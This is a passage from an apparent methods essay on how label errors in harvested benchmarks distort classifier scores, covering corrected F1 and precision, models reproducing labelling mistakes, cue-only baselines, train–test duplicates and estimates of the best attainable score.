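| Share of untagged comments that are sarcastic | α | 2% |
| Share of tagged comments the detector flags | R | 80% |
| Share of untagged comments the detector flags | Q | 3% |

The calculation has four steps:

share of all comments that are sarcastic: p = c × β + (1 − c) × α = 2.24%

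share of all comments flagged: f = c × R + (1 − c) × Q = 3.19%

true recall = ((1 − α) × R − (1 − β) × Q) / (β − α) = 0.81

true F1 = 2 × p × true recall / (p + f) = 0.67

Among 10,000 comments, the detector flags 20 that have a tag and about 300 that don't. Roughly 160 of those 300 are sarcastic, but the usual scoring treats untagged comments as negatives, so it counts all 300 as mistakes. This would give an F1 of 0.12.

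The corrected score is only as accurate as the estimate of α. Khodak and colleagues' small sample gives a 95% interval for α of about 1.1% to 3.6%. Over that interval, the detector's true F1 runs from 0.48 to 0.89. Checking more untagged comments would narrow both ranges.

Software can also estimate α and β from the data without anyone reading the items, but this adds errors. Jain and colleagues tested their correction on twelve datasets by hiding known labels. On a set of bank records, the true AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive above a random negative, was 0.884. When the positive labels were clean, the uncorrected estimate was off by 0.042 on average. Correcting it with the true rates reduced the error to 0.007, but using estimated rates increased it to about 0.09 or more. This case contradicts their conclusion that corrected figures were uniformly more accurate,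 but their advice to report both the corrected and the uncorrected figure is sound.

Even a correct value of α is not enough if the labelled positives differ from the hidden ones. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to estimate any measure based on counts of right and wrong answers, assuming the known positives are a random sample of all positives. The formulas above depend on the same assumption. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2024) points out that this assumption often fails. In health records, for example, doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases, so the undiagnosed cases are mostly mild. Sarcasm tags have the opposite problem if people leave them off when the joke is obvious. A detector might then find a larger share of the untagged sarcasm than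 its recall on tagged comments suggests.

Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024) show in *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification* how label errors can distort a ranking. Geneticists often test software that looks for disease-causing genes against lists of known ones, and count every unlisted gene as harmless. If the listed genes are all correct, this always makes precision look too low. Recall looks too low if the software is better at finding the unlisted disease-causing genes than the listed ones, and too high if it is worse.

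In a simulation, Wang and colleagues compared a classifier that used evidence about proteins with one that used evidence about gene activity. The protein classifier was better, but the other appeared better when the list favoured genes with strong evidence from gene activity, even though the list contained no wrong genes. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should compute F1 from an incomplete list. The corrections are defensible when a random sample of unmarked items shows how many positives are missing and whether a system finds them as often as it finds marked ones. Without such a sample, it is safer to avoid F1.

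Ramola and colleagues show that the confidence cut-off with the highest F1 on positive and unlabelled items is generally not the one with the highest true F1. A system tuned this way can therefore perform worse than it needs to, and correcting its score afterwards does not fix the cut-off. On the same data, the measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives) is too low for any system better than guessing, but its best cut-off stays the same.

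### Answers marked wrong that the text supports

Missing labels still affect scores on data that people have revised. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) had language models extract facts from 500 articles in Re-DocRED, a version of DocRED with many of its missing facts restored. Measured against the benchmark's labels, precision was 0.421 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.307 for GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the roughly 15% of answers whose names the researchers could not match to names in the benchmark.

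Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged samples of the answers that counted as wrong. They found that the article supported 20.5% of those from Qwen and 15.8% of those from GPT-4.1, with 95% intervals of 16.1% to 24.8% and 12.1% to 19.7%. If the judges are right, precision can be corrected directly:

corrected precision = precision + (1 − precision) × share of "wrong" answers that are right

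This gives 0.54 for Qwen and 0.42 for GPT-4.1. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, gave similar results of 0.544 and 0.403.

The effect on F1 is smaller because both models missed most of the recorded facts. Qwen's recall was 0.208 and its F1 was 0.28. The judges' estimate implies that about 1,030 of the 5,039 answers counted as wrong were right. Adding these to both Qwen's matches and the benchmark's facts raises F1 to about 0.34. This is probably an upper estimate, because the judges saw only facts that a model had extracted, and any other facts missing from the benchmark would lower recall.

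The judges attributed another 22.7% of Qwen's "wrong" answers and 20.2% of GPT-4.1's to differences in convention. For example, GPT-4.1 often used a general *location* relation where the benchmark uses one for administrative regions. Lin and colleagues do not count these as label errors, because some are mistakes under the relation's own definition. The judges agreed only moderately about relations, with a kappa of 0.45 for Qwen's answers and 0.39 for GPT-4.1's.

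No person checked the judges' decisions, and the available human evidence cannot settle whether their main finding is right. A later revision of Re-DocRED added 4,719 facts to the same articles, but only for pairs of names that already had a recorded relation. Qwen's precision rose by only 0.006, and none of the additions matched the answers that the models had given for pairs without a recorded relation, which are the answers the finding concerns. People could test the finding by checking a random sample of those answers against the articles.

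## Testing whether the model has learned the labelling errors

Label errors raise a model's score when it copies wrong labels more often than it corrects them. An auditor who has counted the errors therefore still needs to know how the model answers the mislabelled items. Copying is a particular risk with harvested labels because the same rule usually labels both the training set and the test set. The model learns to match the training labels, including the wrong ones, and if the rule makes the same mistake in the test set, the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

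A model can't learn every error, though. Suppose a training set contains 100 memos on headed paper, and the archive filed 70 of them as *letter* and 30 as *memo*. If nothing else on the pages separates the two groups, a model trained to match the labels does best by answering *letter* every time. On similar test pages, it copies all the wrong labels and is marked wrong where the label is correct. If the archive filed only 30 as *letter*, the model does best by answering *memo* and copies none of the errors.

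The arXiv paragraphs labelled *conclusion* that open with thanks may be of this harmless kind, because about 162,000 paragraphs in the dataset are labelled *acknowledgement* and many of them probably open the same way. A model could learn to label such a paragraph *conclusion* only if something else in it, such as a summary of results, showed which heading it came from.

### What a high F1 shows about the data

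Ginev and Miller took their high F1 as some reassurance about the quality of their data. BigVul, a dataset of software vulnerabilities, can be used to test that reasoning because people have checked its labels. Its makers collected code changes that fixed a known security flaw, and labelled as vulnerable every function (a named block of code) that the programmer had changed. But programmers often change other functions too, for example to adjust how they call the repaired one. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier team's finding that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable were.

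The five models that Ding and colleagues trained on BigVul scored between 0.63 and 0.68 in F1 on its test set. If a quarter of the "vulnerable" labels are right and none are missing, label precision is 0.25 and label recall is 1, so a perfect detector would score 0.40, the label ceiling. All five models scored well above that. Even if 40% of those labels were right, the ceiling would be only 0.57.

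The best score also shows that the model copied some of the labelling errors. An F1 of 0.68 requires a recall of at least 0.52, even if every function the model flagged was labelled vulnerable. For every 100 functions labelled vulnerable, the model therefore flagged at least 52, but only about 25 of the 100 labels were right. At least 27 of those 52 matches were therefore copied errors.

BigVul's labels were thus predictable and mostly wrong. A high F1 does rule out many scattered errors, because no model can predict those. For the arXiv statements, the limit on scattered errors is the roughly 9% calculated earlier, but it does not apply to errors that follow a pattern in the text.

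### How often a model copies a wrong label

The most direct check is to take the items an audit found mislabelled and count how often the model gives the old label, the corrected label or something else. Larson and Leach did this for RVL-CDIP, the tobacco archive, after correcting the labels of 1,166 test pages. The benchmark consists of page images, so models that use text need optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the scanned pages into words. They tested LayoutLMv3, which combines these words with their positions and the page image, and a simple classifier that only weighs how often each word occurs.

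| Answer on the 1,166 relabelled pages | LayoutLMv3 | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old, wrong label | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| Corrected label | 15.7% | 34.6% |
| Another label | 8.5% | 8.6% |

LayoutLMv3 got 97.2% of correctly labelled pages right, against 93.0% for the other model, but it copied far more labelling errors. This is probably because it fits the archive's labels more closely, whether they are right or wrong.

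The relabelled pages make up 3.2% of the 36,446 test pages that have a single agreed category. Multiplying that share by the difference between how often a model predicts the old label and how often it predicts the corrected one on the relabelled pages gives the effect on its score. Across all 36,446 pages, the wrong labels raise LayoutLMv3's accuracy by 1.9 points and the word-count classifier's by 0.7. LayoutLMv3 leads by 4.6 points under the old labels and by 3.4 under the corrected ones, so about a quarter of its lead comes from copied errors.

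A model might also give the old label because the page is hard to classify. Zero-shot models provide a comparison because they receive only the category names and no training on the archive, so they can't have learned its filing mistakes. When Larson and Leach corrected the test labels and removed the pages with no agreed category, the zero-shot models gained 2.9 to 6.4 points. Models trained on the original labels changed by between −0.3 and +2.2 points, a smaller improvement, as one would expect if they had been copying the archive's errors.

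Retraining supports the same conclusion. After training on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the same pages rose from 94.6% to 97.5%, about the gain expected if it had classified every relabelled page correctly and its other predictions had stayed the same. The pages therefore seem to contain enough information to identify the corrected category. But the new labels in both the training and test sets follow one team's criteria, so the retrained model may also have learned that team's conventions, especially for distinguishing letters from memos.

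A published score is sometimes enough to prove that a model reproduces labelling errors. The highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which allows at most 480 mismatches with the labels on 40,000 test pages. Larson and Leach found 3,677 test pages that either belong in another category or fit none. A model with that score must have given the archive's wrong label to at least 3,197 of them, or 87%.

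For most benchmarks, an auditor will have only a sample. If 400 items include 42 wrong labels and the model copies about three-quarters of them, the 95% interval for the copying rate extends roughly 13 points to each side. That is narrow enough to distinguish a model that usually copies the errors from one that usually corrects them, but too wide to distinguish two models with similar rates. Ginev and Miller released their models, so anyone with an audited sample of arXiv paragraphs could run this check on the one that scored 0.91.

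Comparisons between models also need identical input. Larson and Leach gave the text models the output of one OCR program, and switching to another changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. The arXiv statements are already text, so they don't need OCR.

### Models that receive only a cue

Another check is to train a model on only a detail that should not be enough to do the task. If the model scores well, the labels are partly predictable without doing the task.

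Larson and Leach trained a classifier using only the identification codes stamped on the tobacco pages for the lawsuits. Its features included each code's position on the page, its first digits and the categories of training pages with nearby numbers. The classifier reached 69% accuracy on 16 categories, where guessing gives about 6%. CLIP, a zero-shot model that received the whole page image, reached 43.7%. Pages with nearby numbers often share a category, possibly because the tobacco companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together.

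A cue-only score measures how much information the cue contains about the labels, but not whether an ordinary model uses it. Larson and Leach tested this by erasing the codes from the test pages. The score of Donut, a published model that reads page images directly, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%, and the seven image models they trained lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Four zero-shot image models gained 0.3 to 1.8 points, so erasing the codes did not make the pages harder in general.

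The codes mattered much less once the labels were corrected. Image models trained and tested on corrected labels lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points when white patches replaced the codes. This fits the earlier finding that models rely on the codes mostly for pages whose content does not support the archive's label. Removing all trace of the codes would probably cause larger losses, because the patches still show where each code was.

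Cue-only models can also be informative for source code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) compares language models with a simple classifier that receives only code metrics, such as a function's length and complexity. The classifier's F1 was 20.3% and the best language model's was 20.7%, compared with about 4% for guessing. The language model's score therefore gives no evidence that it detects anything about security beyond what the metrics capture, although the two may have reached similar scores in different ways.

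For the arXiv statements, the suspected cue is the first word, which Mishra and colleagues call "highly indicative of the label in most cases". On their own all-paragraph task, their best model reached a mean F1 of 87%. A baseline that used only the first word reached 44%, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common class.

Neither result measures the cue in the arXiv statements. Mishra and colleagues worked from PDF files, where the first word of a theorem is often the printed heading "Theorem", whereas the arXiv samples that Ginev and Miller show begin after the heading. Results from Mishra and colleagues' text model indirectly support the claim that first paragraphs are easier. The model reached 76% accuracy on single paragraphs and 87.5% when it could also use the neighbouring ones, and paragraphs from the middle of a proof probably account for much of that difference.

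A first word is also more legitimate evidence than an archive code, because the author wrote it as part of the text. A paragraph that begins "We thank" is usually an acknowledgement, and a person would use the same clue. The first word causes trouble only where it predicts the heading but not the paragraph's function. To test for this, someone could train a classifier on the first word of each arXiv paragraph, compare its score with the 0.39 from always answering *proposition*, and then check whether it and the full model reproduce the same wrong labels.

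### Test items with copies in the training set

A model can match a test label by recalling a nearly identical training item. Larson and Leach count two pages as copies if they are scans of the same page, or the same form or circular letter with different details filled in. They found that 35.2% of the RVL-CDIP test pages have a copy in the training set. The share is 2% for file folders and 82% for specifications. These figures are minimums because the search missed about one match in six.

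Models trained on the original labels scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the 25,923 test pages without a detected copy than on the full test set. The zero-shot image models' scores changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were not harder in themselves. However, 13.1% of their labels were wrong or unsure, compared with 9.4% for pages with copies. When both the training and test labels were corrected, removing pages with copies lowered the trained models' scores by 0.9 to 3.1 points.

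Copies can carry label errors between the training and test sets. If an archive files a form under the wrong category, it has probably filed other copies of that form there too. Of the 1,166 relabelled test pages, 48.4% have a copy in the training set, compared with 36.1% of the correctly labelled pages. The difference comes from the categories in which the relabelled pages occur, but a model could still have seen a near-copy of almost half of them during training. An auditor can count how many of those copies have the same wrong label.

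Fixing the split requires finding the copies, then removing them or keeping them together on one side of it. Splitting the data again at random would not help. The share of copies in the validation set, a separate group of pages used to choose between versions of a model, is 35.4%, almost the same as in the test set.

Even exact copies are easy to miss. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's test items were exact copies of training items, ignoring spaces and line breaks. In DiverseVul, another vulnerability dataset, the figure was still 3.3% after its makers removed duplicates, because they had treated code that differed only in spacing as distinct.

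In the arXiv dataset, each label's folder holds only one copy of any exact text, so the same paragraph can't appear in both the training and test sets with the same label. It can appear in both with different labels, and remembering the training copy then lowers the score. Near-copies can also appear in both sets, because two statements that differ by a single symbol count as different texts.

A model could also learn labelling errors from paragraphs by the same author. Ginev and Miller don't mention keeping each author's paragraphs together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If an author puts every passing comment in a theorem environment, a model could learn to recognize that author's notation and predict the same wrong labels in the test set. Splitting the data by author would show how much of the 0.91 depends on such habits.

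### Testing on data from another source

A model that has learned an archive's filing mistakes gains nothing from them on documents from outside the archive. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents, mostly from a public records site and web searches, and labelled them using their written criteria. This set, RVL-CDIP-N, covers 12 of the 16 categories and includes only clear examples.

| Model | Original test set | RVL-CDIP-N, trained on original labels | RVL-CDIP-N, trained on corrected labels |
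|---|---|---|---|
| Seven image models | 88.7–92.8% | 61.4–71.2% | 73.1–86.9% |
| BERT (text) | 92.3% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5% | 88.8% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM (text and positions) | 93.4% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, positions and image) | 94.8% | 83.7% | 97.2% |

The drop from the original test set has several possible causes. For example, most of the new documents are digital files, which look different from old scans. The new set is otherwise easier, as results from zero-shot models show. SigLIP 2, an image model with no training on the archive, correctly classified 54% of the original test pages and 93% of the new ones.

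Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the training labels more closely. Correcting the training labels and dropping the roughly 7% of pages with no agreed category raised the accuracy of the models in the table by 3.8 to 15.7 points on the new documents. Correcting both the training and test sets in the same way raised their accuracy on the archive's own test pages by only 2.7 to 3.9 points. Much of the damage didn't show up on the original test set because the models could match its wrong labels.

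Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. Versions trained on the original labels recognized 16% to 31% of the 176 handwritten pages, and versions trained on the corrected labels recognized 93%. A set with fewer handwritten pages would have shown a much smaller improvement. The image models still scored 9 to 20 points lower on the new documents after the correction, so the pages' appearance also affects their scores.

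Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with PrimeVul, which applies a stricter rule to code changes from BigVul and three other datasets. It labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if the public description of the flaw points to it. In manual checks, 86% and 92% of the labels from these two rules were right. The F1 of StarCoder2, the best model on BigVul, changed as follows:

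| Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% |

Label errors explain only part of this fall. PrimeVul's training and test sets also share no exact copies, the test code is newer than the training code, and only 2.7% of test functions are vulnerable. A lower share of vulnerable functions reduces F1 even if a model's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. After retraining on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 went from first to last among the five models, although the differences between them were small. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't indicate what current systems can do.

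Labels taken from social media can fail even more completely. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained models to identify people with schizophrenia from their posts. One set of Twitter users was labelled as having the illness because they followed a support organization's account, and a second because they wrote that they had a diagnosis. For a third set, psychiatrists read these statements and kept those that seemed genuine. The researchers tested each model first on held-out users with the same kind of label, then on 20 diagnosed patients and 9 healthy people.

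| Source of training labels | F1 on the same kind of label | F1 on patients | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a support account | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Stating a diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Stated diagnosis that psychiatrists accepted | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The easiest labels to predict gave the worst results on patients. Followers of a support account include carers, clinicians and campaigners, and the model learned how people discuss mental health in public. It classified one healthy person as ill partly because of posts with phrases such as "mental screenshot of notes". In the first test, classifying a campaigner as a patient would have counted as correct.

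The patient test is too small for precise comparisons, and F1 is a poor measure of performance on it. Answering "patient" every time would give an F1 of 0.82, higher than any of the models scored. AUC is more useful. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the follower model's 0.20 means it usually ranked healthy people above patients. In addition, 99% of the posts from patients and healthy participants came from Facebook. Only the model trained on clinical diagnoses had learned from similar posts, while the others faced a change of platform, so some of its advantage does not come from better labels.

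Other research supports this. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* warns that people who state a diagnosis may also write more about their illness, which makes them easier to detect than other patients. It reports substantially worse accuracy when researchers took the labels from one set of posts and tested on another. In the review *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, the two studies with clinical diagnoses had the most conservative results.

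### Why scores can rise on clean data

Repairing a benchmark can raise scores, so label errors do not only inflate them. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels in RVL-CDIP, removed the codes and left out test pages with copies in the training set, all 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original benchmark.

The table below shows the changes step by step for the two models whose copied errors they counted. Its second row is calculated from their results.

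| Cumulative change | LayoutLMv3 | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 94.8% | 88.9% |
| Leave out test pages with no single agreed category | 96.5% | 91.9% |
| Correct the labels of the 1,166 test pages | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Retrain on corrected labels | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Leave out test pages with training copies | 96.6% | 90.3% |
| Remove the codes from training and test pages | 96.5% | 90.3% |

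Label noise had two effects on LayoutLMv3's original score that nearly cancelled out. The model gained 1.9 points by reproducing errors in the labels and lost 1.7 on pages with no single agreed category. Even on those pages, it matched the archive's label about 77% of the time, compared with about 58% for the word-count classifier.

Most of the rise then came from retraining, so the higher final score belongs to a new model. That score shows that the same design can do better with better labels, but it doesn't show that the original model was better than its score suggested. Larson and Leach did not retrain Donut, and its score fell from 95.2% to 86.0% when they made all the changes to the test set alone, mainly because the model depended on the codes.

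A reader also cannot correct a published score by adding up the separate effects. For the 13 retrained models, the sum of the three separate effects was 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than the effect of making all three changes together. Most of this difference arises because test pages without training copies have more bad labels, so removing the copied pages lowers accuracy more before the labels are corrected than afterwards.

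## Estimating the best attainable score when no person has done the task

Ginev and Miller's best model differed from the dataset's label on 9% of test paragraphs. In each case, either the model was wrong, the label was wrong, or the paragraph fits several classes and doesn't show which one its author chose. Auditors can separate model errors from label errors in a sample, but ambiguous paragraphs are harder to recognize until people have attempted the task.

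How much a later model could improve on the reported score of 0.91 depends on how many of the nine mismatches each of the three causes accounts for. If all nine were the model's mistakes, a better model could score 1, but if all nine paragraphs were undecidable, no model that reads only the paragraph could reliably do better than 0.91.

### From "near 1" to "nearly solved"

A reader who sees 0.91 might conclude that classifying scientific statements is a nearly solved problem. Ginev and Miller do not draw that conclusion, which needs four premises:

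1. The model matches 91% of the labels.
2. The matches are correct answers.
3. The best possible system would match nearly all the labels.
4. The distance between the model and that system is small.

The first premise is the reported result, and the second fails to the extent that the model copies label errors. The third concerns the best attainable score, which nobody has measured. If that score is 0.92, the model's 0.91 leaves only one point for later researchers to gain. If it is 0.99, the model has nine times as many mismatches as necessary.

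Assessing the fourth premise requires knowing how well people do on the task, as well as the highest attainable score. If mathematicians scored 0.98 on the same paragraphs, they would have fewer than a quarter of the model's mismatches, and the model's 0.91 would look mediocre. If they scored 0.80, the model would predict authors' headings better than experts do. It could be reading the paragraphs well, or using cues unrelated to their function.

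The opposite conclusion, that 0.91 leaves plenty of room for improvement, also depends on the best attainable score, which is unknown and would have to be well above 0.91.

### How many benchmarks lack a human score

In hand-labelled benchmarks, several annotators often label the same items. Their rate of agreement gives some idea of how hard the task is for people, so it can serve as a rough substitute for a human baseline. A harvested benchmark has no agreement rate because it has no annotators, and each arXiv paragraph has only one label from one author.

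Human baselines are uncommon even among benchmarks in general. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The reviewers answered yes 146 times (32.4%) and no 305 times to the question "Does the paper present a human baseline on the task?"

Those answers add up to 451, six more than the number of papers. Bean and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the totals for several other items also exceed 445. The difference hardly affects the result, since the share would be 31.5% if all six extra answers were yes and 32.8% if all six were no.

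Disagreement between reviewers is a larger source of uncertainty. Two people independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on this item 80.5% of the time (0.61 after correcting for chance), so the true share could be several points higher or lower. The item records only whether a paper presents a human baseline, not whether the people were qualified or worked from the same inputs as the models. The review does not report harvested benchmarks separately.

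### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Researchers use several figures as the "best possible" score. They answer different questions:

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | People's answers with the labels used for scoring |
| Annotator agreement | People's answers with one another |
| Label ceiling | Correct answers with the dataset's labels |
| Irreducible error | The most probable label for each input with the labels that such inputs actually carry |

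Irreducible error, or Bayes error, is the lowest average error rate any system can reach from the given input. It is above zero when the same input can have different labels.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose 10% of an archive's pages are memos on headed paper, all labelled *letter*, and every other label is right. A system that answers every page correctly scores 0.90, which is the label ceiling. A system that learns to label these memos *letter* scores 1, so the irreducible error is zero. Two careful people who each make unrelated mistakes on 2% of the pages agree on about 96% of them, but each scores about 0.88 against the archive's labels.

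The best attainable score in this archive is therefore 1 if the task is to predict where a page was filed, and 0.90 if the task is to recognize what the page is. The best attainable score on the arXiv statements likewise depends on whether the task is to guess the author's heading or to identify the paragraph's function.

### Agreement as an upper limit

Researchers have treated agreement between human judges as an upper limit on scores since at least 1992, when Gale, Church and Yarowsky published *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. They wanted to know what score would count as good for programs that decide which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "crane" means a bird or a machine.

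The lower limit was the score of a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common meaning. It was right 75% of the time on ambiguous words. The upper limit was based on the assumption that researchers can measure a program only as precisely as human judges agree on the answers. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns by meaning and agreed only 68% of the time. With so little agreement, nobody could show that another program was better than the simple one.

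Gale and colleagues responded by changing the task. They gave five judges, including themselves, 82 pairs of lines containing the same word and asked whether the word had the same meaning in both. On average, a judge matched the majority of the five on 96.8% of the pairs. This result shows how much the supposed limit depends on the instructions, although it is not directly comparable with Jorgensen's figure, which measures agreement between individuals.

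They described this limit as one on "our ability to measure performance", not on performance itself. They mentioned a similar limit of about 95% for part-of-speech taggers and noted that most were already close to it. They suggested refining the experiment so that it could still distinguish better programs from worse ones.

Later researchers often treated agreement between annotators as a ceiling on system performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found this claim in papers, university lectures and textbook slides, and argued in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that it is false.

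A system can agree with a human judge more often than two judges agree with each other. Suppose 70% of qualified judges would call a paragraph a definition and 30% would call it a remark. Two judges picked at random both answer *definition* with probability 0.49 and both answer *remark* with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A system that always answers *definition*, the more common answer, agrees with a random judge 70% of the time.

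Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who classified items partly at random. They trained a simple model on 1,000 labelled items, tested it on 100 more, and repeated the process 100 times. The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58.

They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more consistent, withholding from the model some information the annotators used, and making some models answer partly at random. The model scored above the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In the other eight, it lacked some of the annotators' information, and in seven of these it also answered partly at random. Agreement can therefore exceed a model's score when people know something relevant that the model does not, as a mathematician with the whole paper would.

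Real systems have also scored above annotator agreement. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Boguslav and Cohen that found 20 examples in six papers. They warn that a false ceiling can waste resources. For example, researchers collected new ratings for SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated for similarity, partly because systems had reached the agreement level on older sets, which might still have been useful.

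Agreement is still informative, since runs with higher agreement in the first simulation tended to have higher model scores (correlation 0.48). If mathematicians agreed on only 70% of arXiv paragraphs, that would be good evidence that the task is hard, but it would not show that a score of 0.91 is impossible or that the model's score reflects measurement error rather than skill.

### A ceiling from 100 news questions

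Even without a full human baseline, researchers can estimate the best attainable score on a benchmark built from unannotated text by closely reading a sample of it. The best-documented example is a set of reading-comprehension questions that a team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built from news articles in 2015.

CNN and the *Daily Mail* publish bullet-point summaries with their articles. The team removed one name from a bullet point, asked systems to find it in the article, and used it as a harvested label. This produced about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 879,000 from the *Daily Mail*.

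To stop systems from answering from general knowledge, the team replaced the names with numbered markers. Software identified which names and phrases referred to the same person or thing and gave them the same marker. When it made a mistake, the article and the question could use different markers for the same person, making the correct answer impossible to work out.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, drew 100 CNN questions at random and sorted them by what a reader would need to do. They also counted how many their two systems answered correctly:

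| Kind of question | Questions | Simple classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article repeats the words around the missing name | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| The article gives only partial clues | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| The reader must combine several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The software linked names wrongly | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |
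| Total | 100 | 66 | 74 |

They considered the last two kinds, 25 questions in all, essentially unanswerable, and concluded that training a model to an accuracy much above 75% would be difficult.

Chen and colleagues' neural network reached 73.6% on the CNN test set, up from 66.8% for the best earlier single model. It still missed more than a quarter of the questions, but its score was between one and two points below their estimated ceiling. On the 75 sampled questions that they considered answerable, the network got 70 right, or 93%.

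Chen and colleagues also noticed that other teams' new results were converging on similar scores, and took this as a further sign that systems were nearing the limit. They saw little room for more sophisticated methods to improve results on this dataset.

Only 2 of the 100 categorized questions required combining several sentences, and most needed just one relevant sentence, so the benchmark tested little reading comprehension. The ceiling showed how much scores could still improve, but a score near it did not mean that the network could understand articles as a person does.

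The 75% figure is rough because it comes from only 100 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 8.5 points to each side. Systems can also guess correctly. Of the 25 "unanswerable" questions, the network matched the expected answer on 4 and the classifier on 6. Adding those guesses would put the practical limit at 79% to 81%, which may explain how a combination of five networks scored 77.6% on the test set. The 75% figure is also not a human baseline, because Chen and colleagues judged whether a person could answer the questions and did not report how many people got right.

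Part of this ceiling came from how the dataset's makers prepared the text. Better software could have fixed the eight questions with wrongly linked names. The arXiv statements may have similar problems, since their makers removed punctuation and kept only the first paragraph. Someone who reads 100 of them should therefore note whether the original formatting or the text that follows would make an undecidable paragraph clear.

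### Estimating irreducible error from several judgements

If several people have judged each item, their disagreements can provide a more formal estimate. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, describe a method for tasks with two classes. It takes the share of judges who gave the less common answer to each item, then averages these shares over all items. The calculation requires neither a model nor the texts.

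Suppose ten judges decide whether each of five paragraphs is a definition:

| Paragraph | *Definition* | *Not a definition* | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.18 |

If these shares reflect how all qualified judges would answer, the best possible system's answer will differ from a randomly chosen judge's answer 18% of the time, so the highest attainable accuracy is 82%. With more than two classes, the lowest possible error for each item is one minus the largest share.

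The estimate applies to the benchmark only if the judgements come from the same process as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues saw why this condition matters when they applied their method to the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used judgements from a later project, in which about 50 people had judged each test image. They divided the ten classes into two groups in several ways, and each time a model's error on the original labels was below the estimated minimum. For one grouping, the model's error was only 0.05%.

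Ishida and colleagues traced this to how people had labelled the images. The makers of CIFAR-10 found the photographs by searching for class names, shrank them, and asked people to remove the mistakes. The later judges saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. Against labels drawn from these later judgements, the model's error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

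Harvested labels are especially likely to break this condition. An arXiv author knows what comes after the first paragraph, while a judge would see only that paragraph. The judges' disagreements would therefore indicate how well a system could predict other judges' answers rather than authors' headings, and the model's 0.91 could exceed the resulting limit even if the calculation were correct.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a correction that uses one label per item from the original process. For the arXiv statements, that label could be the author's heading. The method replaces the share of judges who answered *definition* for each paragraph with a probability. These probabilities fit the headings as closely as possible, under the condition that a paragraph with a higher share never gets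 a lower probability. If 60% of judges call each of 100 similar paragraphs a definition, but authors labelled 90 of them that way, the corrected probability would be about 0.90, and the estimated error for those paragraphs would fall from 0.40 to 0.10.

This works if paragraphs that more judges call definitions are more likely to carry the heading "Definition". The condition would fail if headings depended heavily on something the judges overlook, such as an author's personal habits. Ushio and colleagues prove their result only for two classes, so for the arXiv statements it would cover one class against all the others, not the full 13-class task.

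Ushio and colleagues show that with few judgements per item, the uncorrected estimate is too low on average, because people sometimes agree by chance. If 80% of all judges would call a paragraph a definition, its true irreducible error is 0.20. A single judge always gives an estimate of zero, because one vote contains no disagreement. Three judges give 0.16 on average, and ten give almost 0.20. Evenly split paragraphs need more judges, since ten give 0.38 on average when the true value is 0.50. With about 50 judges per image, the average shortfall on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.3 percentage points.

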